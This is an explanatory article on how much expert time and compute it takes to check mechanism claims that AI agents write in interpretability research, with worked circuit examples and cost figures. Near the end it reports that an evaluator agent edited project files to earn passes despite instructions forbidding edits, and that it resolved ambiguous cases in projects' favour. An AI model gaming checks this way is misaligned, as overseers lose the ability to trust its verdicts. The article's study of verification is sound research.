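# What it costs people to check mechanism claims written by AI agents

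## What is a mechanism claim, and what does it take to check one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. Researchers in this field usually produce mechanism claims. A mechanism claim is a statement that certain internal parts of a model produce a behaviour in a stated way. Teams of researchers used to make these claims slowly, by hand. AI agents, which are language models that can plan, write code and run it over many steps, now run the same kinds of experiment and write up the results. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about evaluating these agents, Tan said that by 2025 the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Whoever receives an agent's report has to decide how much of it to check and how, because repeating the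 whole analysis would defeat the purpose of using the agent.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. John, whose name appears twice, is the subject of that clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Interpretability in the Wild* that 26 of the model's attention heads produce the answer, and that one of them, head 9.9, copies the name.

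The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. The attention heads carry information from one word's position in the text to another's. The MLP is a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. A component is any one of these parts that someone has assigned a role. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that someone claims carries out a task.

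In outline, some heads in the proposed circuit detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Other heads bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers heads called name movers away from "John". The name movers, including head 9.9, attend to "Mary" (they draw information from that word's position) and copy the name to the output.

That account contains five claims, from weakest to strongest: head 9.9 matters to the answer, its function is to copy names, the 26 heads suffice for the task, nothing important is missing from them, and the same account holds on other inputs. Any of these can be false while the weaker ones are true, so each needs its own evidence.

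### Whether a head matters, and what its job is

Researchers test whether a head matters through interventions, which means they change a model's internal values and observe the effect on its output. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. One way to do this is to set the contribution to zero, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's average value. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name it was or that one name occurs twice. An average over ordinary task sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats.

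Activation patching, the other common intervention, replaces a component's output with the value it takes on a different input. To patch head 9.9, a researcher runs the model on the same sentence with other names, records the head's output, inserts it into the run on the Mary sentence, and measures how far the model's score for "Mary" falls.

The logit difference measures that fall. A logit is the raw score the model assigns to a candidate next word, and the logit difference is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Across 100,000 test sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. A form of patching that isolates a head's direct effect on the output identified three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, whose replacement sharply reduced the difference. Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, because those two heads normally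 shift the scores away from the correct name.

Ablation can understate the importance of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues ablated all of them at once, the lead dropped by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over their function. An agent that concluded from the 5% drop that the name movers are unimportant would be wrong, even if it reported every number correctly.

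A head can also matter without doing the job described in a report. The job proposed for head 9.9 is to attend to the right name and copy whatever it attends to. On the task's sentences, the name movers placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more attention a name received, the more strongly the head's output favoured it. Wang and colleagues then tested the copying separately from where the head attends. They took the model's internal state at a name, applied the head's weights as if it attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five top-ranked words. It was in more than 95% of cases for each name mover, but in less than 20% for an average head, so the high rate is not typical of heads in general.

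The evidence for other heads in the same circuit is weaker. For the heads that detect the repeated name, the paper lists several checks that its authors skipped for lack of time. A label that looks sound on one set of sentences can also fail on another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous word. On 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

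### Whether the circuit is enough

The claim that 26 heads suffice is a claim about faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) for that of the circuit when ablation has removed every head outside it. The gap between them is

|F(M) − F(C)|

and a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. Suppose that on two sentences the full model puts "Mary" ahead by 4.0 and 3.0, and the circuit alone by 3.4 and 2.8. Then F(M) is 3.5, F(C) is 3.1, the gap is 0.4, and the circuit keeps 89% of the lead. For the published circuit the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so it kept 87%.

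Wang and colleagues measured that percentage by intervening only on attention heads and leaving every MLP running. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only with the MLPs in place, and the paper doesn't explain most of what the MLPs contribute.

Faithfulness also cannot show that nothing is missing. Imagine a model with two separate circuits, A and B, either of which produces a lead of 3.5 without the other. A report that describes only A has a faithfulness gap of zero. Now ablate A in the whole model and in the reported circuit alike: the model still leads by 3.5 through B, and the reported circuit is down to nothing. Completeness is the requirement that no such divergence appears. For every set K of components in the circuit,

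|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A search that built up K one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. The paper reports this failure openly, and it is a serious one: the published circuit and the model can come apart almost completely under the right combination of ablations.

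Ranking circuits by faithfulness alone can favor the less complete one, as a smaller circuit in the same paper shows. It omits the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but random ablations were enough to show that it is incomplete.

Minimality is the opposite safeguard, against heads that do not belong. For each head v there must be some set K such that removing v on top of K changes the circuit's performance:

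|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

should be large for at least one K. Every head in the circuit passed, with effects of at least 1% of the model's lead. This shows that each head contributes somewhere, which is a good deal less than proving that no smaller circuit would do.

### Whether it holds on other inputs

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, so their numbers describe only those sentences. They then used the circuit to predict how the model would behave on different ones. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it wrong more often. They added a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause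 the increase.

The successful prediction supports the account of how the model detects the repeated name, but it doesn't show that the full account holds for the new sentences. In those sentences, the heads that steer the name movers also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis hadn't covered. The paper also acknowledges that a person could have found the confusing sentences without knowing the circuit.

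A model's measured success rate depends on the test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model and task, reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Ranking one name above another is easier than producing the right word outright, and the prompts may differ too. Readers can't properly interpret a success rate unless the report also gives the prompts and the scoring rule.

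### What the agent hands over, and what checking costs

An agent's report on such a circuit has several parts: a plan of the experiments, the code, the logs of what ran and what it returned, the numbers drawn from the logs, and the prose that interprets them. Tan asks agents for a plan, a code repository and a written finding, and has seen inconsistencies between them, such as ablations that appear in the write-up but not in the code.

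The agent that Haklay and colleagues built runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and starts from 20 prompts and a list of components already known to belong to a circuit. For each component, it reviews the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, such as patching or inspecting where a head attends. It then returns a short description of the component's job with a brief summary of the evidence. A further step groups components with similar descriptions without running new experiments. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per analysis and made 6,382 across six tasks, more than most readers will go through by hand. Since the circuit was an input, the agent's claims concern only what each component does. Any claim that the circuit is sufficient or complete depends on the work of the people who found it.

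Checking a mechanism claim takes expert hours and compute, and it causes delay. Expert hours are the time needed from a person who can read the code and judge whether an experiment bears on the claim. Compute is the processing needed to rerun the studied model and to run any language model that helps with the check. Delay is the calendar time between receiving a report and being able to act on it. People can often reduce one of these by accepting more of another. For example, having a second agent do an independent rerun takes more compute but fewer expert hours.

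Compute is the easiest of the three to estimate in advance. The table measures it in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on one prompt. The figures exclude calculating the averages for ablation.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Forward passes with 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9 matters | Patching or ablation, plus a search for backup heads | 1,500 for one patching test |
| It copies names | Tests that could tell copying from rival descriptions | Depends on the tests someone devises |
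| The 26 heads suffice | Faithfulness | 1,000 |
| Nothing important is missing | Completeness under ablation | About 67 billion to try every set of heads |
| It holds on other inputs | The same tests on new prompts | The same again for each new kind of prompt |

A stronger claim does not always take more effort to check. Sufficiency takes little effort to test. A claim about what an attention head does may need little compute but a lot of an expert's time, because someone has to think of the rival descriptions. How much time that takes has to be measured in practice.

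### The dispute over "clean" neurons

A public dispute in late 2026 was about these differences of strength. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October from the AI company Goodfire, argued that individual neurons are far easier to interpret than the field had believed, and recommended testing explanations with "experiments at agentic scale". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. He called the essay a working hypothesis and warned that the figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that, with modern AI tools, he could interpret about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with the 1.7% he could interpret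 in 2023. As thezvi pointed out in *I Can See Everything*, the 1.7% and 90% figures don't measure the same thing. Some OpenAI employees called it a historic moment. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In the Hindustan Times article, he also doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. Both objections, one about how a neuron's job is defined and the other about what the description leaves out, could hold even if every measurement were correct.

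The essay's best-known example shows that two people can agree on the data about a neuron and still disagree about its function. Cammarata looked at a neuron in an image model that had long been famous for responding to both cats and cars, and reinterpreted it as a detector of V shapes. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, according to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics.

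In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported firmer tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model and gave a second model only the descriptions. The second model predicted whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy when the comparison was random text. This comparison is lenient because even a vague description can separate the passages that most activate a neuron from random ones. Simulating a neuron's activity from its description was harder. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

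Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to a model's output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron, in a Llama model, adds the word "John" to two unrelated answers, John the Ripper (a password-cracking program) and John the Evangelist. An earlier automated description of when that neuron fires does not mention "John".

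## Is checking a circuit in principle easier than finding it?

An agent's report saves its reader work only if checking a circuit takes less effort than finding one. Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. The claim that 26 heads suffice for a task is like a filled-in Sudoku, because anyone can test it directly. But testing those heads doesn't show that no smaller circuit would do, just as checking one correct grid doesn't show that the puzzle has no other solution.

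### Searching for a circuit and testing one

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each is either in a circuit or out of it. That gives 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) possible circuits, far more than anyone could try. Testing whether a proposed circuit suffices takes two runs per prompt, one ordinary and one altered, however long the search took.

This comparison overstates the advantage of checking, because nobody finds circuits by trying every possible one. A common automated method starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal that leaves the behaviour roughly intact. One pass over the heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 tests. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares this method with a faster and a slower one. The faster one, a binary search, needs about eight tests for 144 heads, because the number of tests grows only with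 the logarithm of the network's size. The slower one repeats its passes until no single part can be removed, and needs at most about 10,000 tests. Finding a circuit that passes the test therefore takes roughly eight to 10,000 times as many tests as checking it, a much smaller advantage than 2^144 suggests.

If the circuit is allowed to be any size, finding one takes no work, since the whole network suffices for anything the network does. Sufficiency is informative only together with a claim that the circuit is small or has no superfluous parts, and those claims are harder to check than sufficiency.

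### Claims that something does not exist

Suppose an AI agent claims that 26 heads suffice and that no smaller subset of them would. Testing all 2^26 subsets (about 67 million) on 500 prompts requires about 34 billion runs, which would take 39 days at an assumed 10,000 runs a second. A determined checker could do that, but each additional head doubles the work, so a circuit of 40 heads would take about 1,700 years at the same speed.

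Refuting the claim that a circuit is the smallest that works is far easier than confirming it, because one smaller circuit that works is enough. If faithfulness is the only standard, Wang and colleagues had already found one for the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Their smaller circuit was more faithful than their larger one.

Removing the 26 heads one at a time takes only 26 tests, but it can fail to show which heads are needed. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example of a circuit with three parts, in which one computes the right answer and the other two cancel each other out. Removing either of the cancelling parts makes the output wrong, but removing both makes it right again. Testing the parts singly would suggest that all three are essential, when the first alone is enough.

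The shortcut is valid when faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Then, if a circuit fails without a particular head, every smaller circuit without that head fails too, so 26 tests can replace 67 million. Faithfulness is not monotonic for the name circuit, since adding the backup and opposing heads widened the gap. Hadad and colleagues prove that it is monotonic under a stricter test, which requires the circuit to match the model across a whole region of inputs, including when the excluded parts take any values they could have on a region at least as large. The proof also assumes that any mixture of those values counts as possible.

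The claim that nothing important is missing is even harder to confirm. The named circuit leaves out 118 heads, which form 2^118 sets, or about 3 × 10^35. A checker could ablate every group of up to three omitted heads in the full model, which takes about 274,000 tests, but this wouldn't find a backup head that does nothing until part of the circuit fails. To find such a head, the checker has to ablate heads inside and outside the circuit together. Confirming the strongest version of the claim means checking all 2^144 combinations, as many as there were circuits to search.

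Wang and colleagues used a completeness test that partly avoids this problem, because it can expose an omission without identifying the missing head. But a full version would still have to cover every subset of the 26 heads.

### What complexity theory adds

These counts assume the checker has no faster method than trying every case. Computational complexity theory studies whether a faster method can exist by analyzing how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied this theory to circuits in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of neurons arranged in layers. The MLP blocks in transformers such as GPT-2 are networks of this kind.

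A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, a completed grid shows that a Sudoku has a solution. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way to solve it would give a quick way to solve every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick way to solve any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP, so it is hard to solve but its solutions are easy to check.

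The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, come with evidence that is easy to check. For example, a second solution would immediately refute the claim "This Sudoku has no second solution." The class Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP. Its hardest problems involve deciding whether something exists that passes a test on every possible case, so even a proposed solution is hard to check.

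| Question about the network | Finding the answer | Checking a proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit, of limited size, gives the model's output on a known input? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy: run it |
| Which circuit, of limited size, does so on every possible input? | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) | Hard |
| Which small set of neurons changes the output on a known input when ablated? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy: ablate them |
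| Can the model lose any few of these neurons without changing its output on a known input? | Hard (coNP-complete) | Easy for "no", hard for "yes" |
| Which neurons fire strongly on one list of inputs and weakly on another? | Easy | Easy |
| Which circuit works on a known input and has one neuron it cannot lose? | Easy | Easy |

The last row describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which may contain any number of useless neurons but has at least one known to be essential. They argue that the common method of removing one part at a time is good at finding such circuits, which would explain why automated searches so often return circuits with parts that do nothing.

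The small-circuit problems in the table stay hard even when the network has few layers, or when the searcher would accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest. Counting the sufficient circuits is also hard, which matters because several different ones can fit the same data.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asked which parts of an image a digit classifier can do without. The classifier divides each image into 16 blocks. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every decision, but on all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible images, it needed 15. For each of the four extra blocks, the classifier gave different predictions for two images that differed only in that block. Someone who had tested only the 510 images would have called those four blocks unnecessary. The study concerns parts of the input, not the internal parts that make up a circuit, but a circuit that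 passes on 500 prompts could likewise leave out parts that matter on other prompts.

Simas also shows why a hardness result need not prevent checking. Proving that a classifier can do without even one input is coNP-complete in general. But this classifier was a decision tree, which sorts images by a series of simple questions, and its structure allowed a complete check without going through 4.3 billion images.

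These results describe the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, any fast method for an NP-hard problem must fail on some networks. The proofs construct networks that encode problems already known to be hard, and nobody has shown that training produces such networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that existing programs solve many NP-complete problems well in practice, and that the problems in the table about known inputs could be translated for those programs. Brute force also remains possible on small cases, such as the 39-day check of 26 heads.

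### Statistical tests of a whole circuit

A checker who can't try every case can sample. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed tests that need no search through possible circuits and applied them to six published circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning researchers had compiled a known program into a network's weights and so knew the true circuit in advance. The other four came from trained models. They included GPT-2 small's name circuit and its circuit for completing phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. All the tests treat a circuit as a set of edges, the connections between heads and MLPs.

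The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model prompt by prompt. If they perform equally well, each should score higher on about half the prompts, so the circuit passes if it scores higher on 40% to 60% of them. This is stricter than requiring a small average gap. A circuit that kept 87% of the model's lead on every prompt would fail because it would never score higher than the model.

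For the independence test, the checker removes the circuit from the model and scores what is left. If the circuit alone performs the task, the remainder's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score.

Minimality is harder to test because nobody knows in advance which edges are useless. Shi and colleagues therefore added a random path to the circuit, assumed it contributes nothing, and measured how much the score changes when they remove one of the path's edges. If removing one of the circuit's own edges changes the score no more than that, the edge is unnecessary.

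Both synthetic circuits passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests can identify a true circuit. Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the name circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Of the remaining two circuits, both from very small models, one passed the independence and minimality tests and the other passed only minimality.

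The GPT-2 circuits did well against a lower standard, since they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% as many edges as the whole model. So the people who found them had located something real, even though the circuits include unnecessary parts and leave out some that matter.

Sampling also takes little compute. The minimality test on the GPT-2 circuits used 10,000 random edges. With 500 prompts and two runs per prompt for each edge, that is 10 million runs. They would take 17 minutes at the same speed at which testing every subset of 26 heads would take 39 days. But the checker learns less, because the test looks for single unnecessary edges and can miss a group of edges that is unnecessary only as a whole.

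The equivalence and independence tests have two weaknesses that matter especially when an agent runs them. A circuit passes if the tests detect no difference, so using too few prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues also did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure. An agent's statement that a circuit passed therefore means little without the number of prompts and an estimate of how large a failure had to be for the test to catch it.

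The other weakness is in how researchers use the damage done by removing a circuit, which they often cite as evidence that the circuit matters. Shi and colleagues tested removal by replacing values in the model with values from a slightly altered prompt. Removing the entire model this way did less damage than removing either GPT-2 circuit alone. They concluded that this measure can't establish a circuit's quality by itself.

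### Circuits that come with a proof

A circuit may fail on inputs close to the ones a checker samples, however many those are. Hadad and colleagues addressed this for image classifiers. They joined the network to a copy of the proposed circuit so that both receive the same image, then gave the pair to a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every image in a small region around a known one.

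The usual search first judged each removal on sampled images, and the verifier then checked the finished circuits. Only 46.5% of the circuits on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and 19.2% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, agreed with the network throughout the region. When the verifier had to approve every removal, all the circuits agreed with the network throughout the region, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 parts instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. But the average search took 50 minutes instead of about a quarter of a second on CIFAR-10, and ten minutes instead of a third of a second on MNIST.

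The method has not been applied to language models. The networks tested were small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions, and certified circuits averaged between about 5 and 66 neurons or filters (a filter is a group of neurons that looks for one pattern across an image). Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Text is also harder because words can't change by tiny amounts the way pixel values can, so it is less clear which inputs near a prompt like "John gave a drink to" a proof should cover.

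### The dispute over verification in alignment research

Researchers also disagree about whether alignment research in general, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is easier to check than to do. Several AI companies hope to hand much of this work to AI agents, and whether that is safe depends partly on whether people can check the results.

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation. He gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People are poor at finding all the bugs, but if another model points out a possible bug, they can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

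His example fits the complexity results well. A bug is a counterexample, as is a smaller circuit that works or a prompt on which the circuit fails, and counterexamples are easy to check. The example gives less support to the claim that no bugs remain, because if the second model finds nothing, the code may be correct or the model may have missed a bug.

Checking can also be harder than producing, as a standard example from computer science shows. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. A customer doesn't have to judge every possible program, though. They can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one or a proof. The reader of an agent's report can likewise send back a claim that arrives without checkable evidence. This works only if the reader notices that the evidence is inadequate,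 so it doesn't protect against unsound arguments that look sound.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses that last case. It argues that alignment research is full of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Errors in such work would go undetected even if no agent were trying to deceive. Correct results could also mislead if someone combined them into an overconfident assessment of a system's safety.

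People often catch mistakes of this kind later, when something built on them fails. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the same institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment research may have few tasks where it is safe to wait for the outcome. For example, it would be unsafe to release a powerful system to find out whether it is aligned.

Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating the field safely, though he considers failure plausible. He proposes automating the more testable research first and using it to help automate conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate.

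Circuit claims are among the easier ones to check, because a checker can safely ablate a head in GPT-2 small and repeat the experiment as often as they like. The interpretation is harder to check. No formula determines whether "copies names" is the right description of head 9.9, or whether there is a better one that nobody has thought of.

### How the answer varies by claim

Whether checking is easier depends on the claim. If an agent tested all 144 heads to find one that matters, the reader has to retest only that one. A claim that a circuit is sufficient on a stated set of prompts is also easier to check, because two runs per prompt are enough, however the agent found the circuit.

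Checking a claim about what a component does is not guaranteed to be easier than coming up with it. Confirming that a neuron fires on one list of inputs and not on another is quick, but finding such a neuron is also quick. Ruling out other descriptions of what an attention head does may take as much thought as the original analysis.

A reader can easily disprove the claim that no smaller circuit would do, but can rarely confirm it. A useful compromise is to ask the agent to show something weaker, such as that the circuit fails when any one or two of its heads are removed. For 26 heads, that takes 351 tests. The claim that nothing important is missing is the hardest to check, because fully confirming it means covering as many combinations as the original search could have considered. Sampling can uncover an omission but can't rule one out.

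The work needed to check that the same account holds on other inputs depends on which inputs the agent means. Testing a handful of new kinds of prompt is practical. If the agent claims that the circuit works on every possible input, even a correct circuit is hard to confirm, and the available proofs cover only small regions around known images in small networks.

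## How many hours does checking take in practice?

Few researchers have measured how many hours people spend checking mechanism claims. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had experts check 30 interpretability projects, recorded how long they took, and compared their verdicts with those of an AI agent that used the same checklist. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average.

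### Thirty projects and one checklist

The projects fall into three groups of ten. In the first, an AI agent tried to replicate published work, such as the name circuit in GPT-2 small. In the second, an agent worked on an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm or how it maps misspelled words to the right ones. The third group is code that human researchers released with their papers.

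Each project included a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough explaining how to run the code, and a report. Most of the human researchers hadn't published plans, so Bai and colleagues extracted the goals and methods from those researchers' papers.

The evaluating agent, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It gives a pass or a fail on up to 23 items, which fall under three headings:

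- Coherence: the conclusions should match the recorded results, the code should carry out the plan, and the report should justify its choices and give error bars or some other measure of uncertainty. For agent-written projects, the evaluator also checks that the work followed its instructions.
- Reproducibility: the code should run and compute what the project says it computes. The same model then repeats the experiments in a fresh session, using the plan and code but not the report. A separate agent compares the new results with the old ones and accepts deviations of up to 5%.
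- Generalizability: the finding should hold on a new model and on new data. The evaluator gets three attempts to find suitable ones, and a single successful example is enough for a pass.

Three of the paper's authors did the human checks, one per project. They followed the same instructions as the agent, so their hours include reproducing the results and testing whether they generalized. Someone who only read the report would finish sooner.

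### Hours per project

| Type of project | Person's time | Agent's time | Agreement on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent replicates published work | 1.0 hour | Under 30 minutes | 86.4% |
| Agent answers an open question | 2.3 hours | Under 30 minutes | 80.5% |
| Code released by human researchers | 3.35 hours | About 1 hour | 80.5% |

Bai and colleagues say replications were quick to check because the experiments were well defined and the code bases were small. Open questions took longer because the judge first had to understand a hypothesis and method that the agent had devised. The human projects had the most code, and their goals were scattered through a paper.

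The 2.3-hour figure is the most relevant one for someone who receives an agent's report on a new question. The one-hour figure is probably too low for that case, because a judge who knows the published circuit already knows roughly what a correct answer looks like. At 2.3 hours each, 20 reports a week would take one expert 46 hours, which is more than a full-time job.

The agent's times are harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues ran the agent three times on every project but don't say whether the reported times cover one run or all three. They also don't give its API cost, the fee for using an AI company's model. The times leave out the work of reading the agent's verdicts and deciding whether to believe them.

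### What the checks caught

The experts found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and reported 51 more. If all 138 were genuine, the experts found 63% of them and the agent found 86%. These percentages don't account for any failures that both missed.

Most of the additional failures MechEvalAgent found concerned reproducibility and generalizability, which take people the most time to check. In one replication, a metric differed from the reported value by more than 8%, and the human judge hadn't noticed. In another project, the judge criticized the research agent for switching to a larger model without justification. MechEvalAgent inspected the code and found that the research agent switched only after the first model failed to load.

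The experts did better on some questions of scope. One agent-written report on multilingual instructions gave a neuron a support value of +0.13, as if this were an average over the whole task. A human judge noticed that the number came from the translation part alone. The report would be misleading even if the code ran without errors and returned +0.13 every time.

Bai and colleagues also tested how much the agent depended on running code. One reduced version could read only the final report, and another could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average. Both versions marked too many items as failed, so a reader who relied on them would waste hours on false alarms. Part of the drop may be due to the mix of items, since the version that couldn't run code skipped the coherence items, on which the full agent and the experts agreed most often. A reader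 can spot some failures without running anything. For example, the agent that wrote one report claimed that the evidence strongly supported its hypothesis, even though it had measured the circuit's performance as negative.

### How far to trust the counts

Agreement above 80% is hard to interpret because only one expert judged each project, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. Some agreement would also arise by chance. MechEvalAgent passed roughly three-quarters of the items, and two judges who each passed three-quarters of them at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

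The figure of 51 additional failures is less certain. An item counted as failed if the agent failed it in any of its three runs, whereas the experts judged each project once. If, for example, each run had a 2% chance of wrongly failing a sound item and the runs erred independently, the chance that at least one of the three would fail it is 5.9%. When Bai and colleagues instead counted an item as failed only if two of the three runs failed it, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%, which suggests that some of the extra failures came from a single run.

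The experts also rated the agent's verdicts, and the average was above 4.7 out of 5 under every heading. This is evidence that most of the verdicts were reasonable, but the raters co-wrote the paper. They also rated only the first run, so a failure that appeared only in a later run got no human rating.

Many of the extra failures may also have little to do with whether a mechanism claim is true. The agent and the experts agreed on whether the code contained redundant blocks in only 30% to 40% of projects, which implies 18 to 21 disagreements. Bai and colleagues explain that the agent marked down copied code that the experts let pass. Copied code doesn't make an account of an attention head wrong. If those disagreements are among the 51, they make up more than a third of them. More seriously, all 20 agent-written projects and four of the ten human ones lacked any measure of uncertainty.

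The paper's numbers are also not fully consistent. An appendix gives the average number of issues per project that only the agent found. Over 30 projects, those averages add up to about 137 issues, far more than 51. These averages may instead cover every failure that either side found, since that total is 138.

The evaluator also needed supervision. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files in ways that justified a pass, although its instructions forbade edits. Bai and colleagues then restricted its file access and tracked every change. It still sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, and it tended to resolve ambiguous cases in the project's favor. Counting a failure in any run is a reasonable correction for this leniency, but someone still has to confirm the suspected failures. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the tool, lists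 how to evaluate the evaluator among its unsolved problems.

### What the agent's own work costs

Producing an explanation can be very cheap. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) estimated the API cost of having an agent explain a small circuit that someone had already located. The agent works much like the one Haklay and colleagues built and can test up to three proposals for each component's role.

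The 84 circuits contained 1.94 components on average. They came from small networks trained to follow known programs, so Khan and colleagues could compare each explanation with the right answer.

| Model running the agent | API cost per circuit | Component given the right type of role | Circuit's task described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.40 | 76% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.92 | 74% | 63% |
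| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $1.76 | 79% | 75% |

Bai and colleagues' experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $220, or 125 to 550 times as much as one explanation from Khan and colleagues' agent. The comparison is only illustrative because the tasks differ. The experts checked whole projects, reran experiments and tried the findings on new models, while the agent explained about two components at a time in a circuit it was given.

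The low price also doesn't include checking whether the explanation is right. Khan and colleagues tried the same agent on a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. They had no known program to compare against, so they worked out each component's role by hand, using interventions on 99 prompts. Three people then rated the agent's descriptions of the ten components. Eight were correct with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro had described the tasks of the small circuits best, but here only one of its descriptions was correct and seven were wrong. Scoring well on circuits with known answers therefore didn't justify skipping the check on this one.

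### A simple cost model

The cost of a check can be divided into four parts: reading the report and code, setting up the experiments so that they run, running them, and judging whether the results support the claim. If w is the price of an expert hour, the cost C is

C = w × (reading + setting up + judging) + running

The three parts in brackets are hours of a person's time. Running mostly costs money for compute and API calls, although a person may have to wait for the results.

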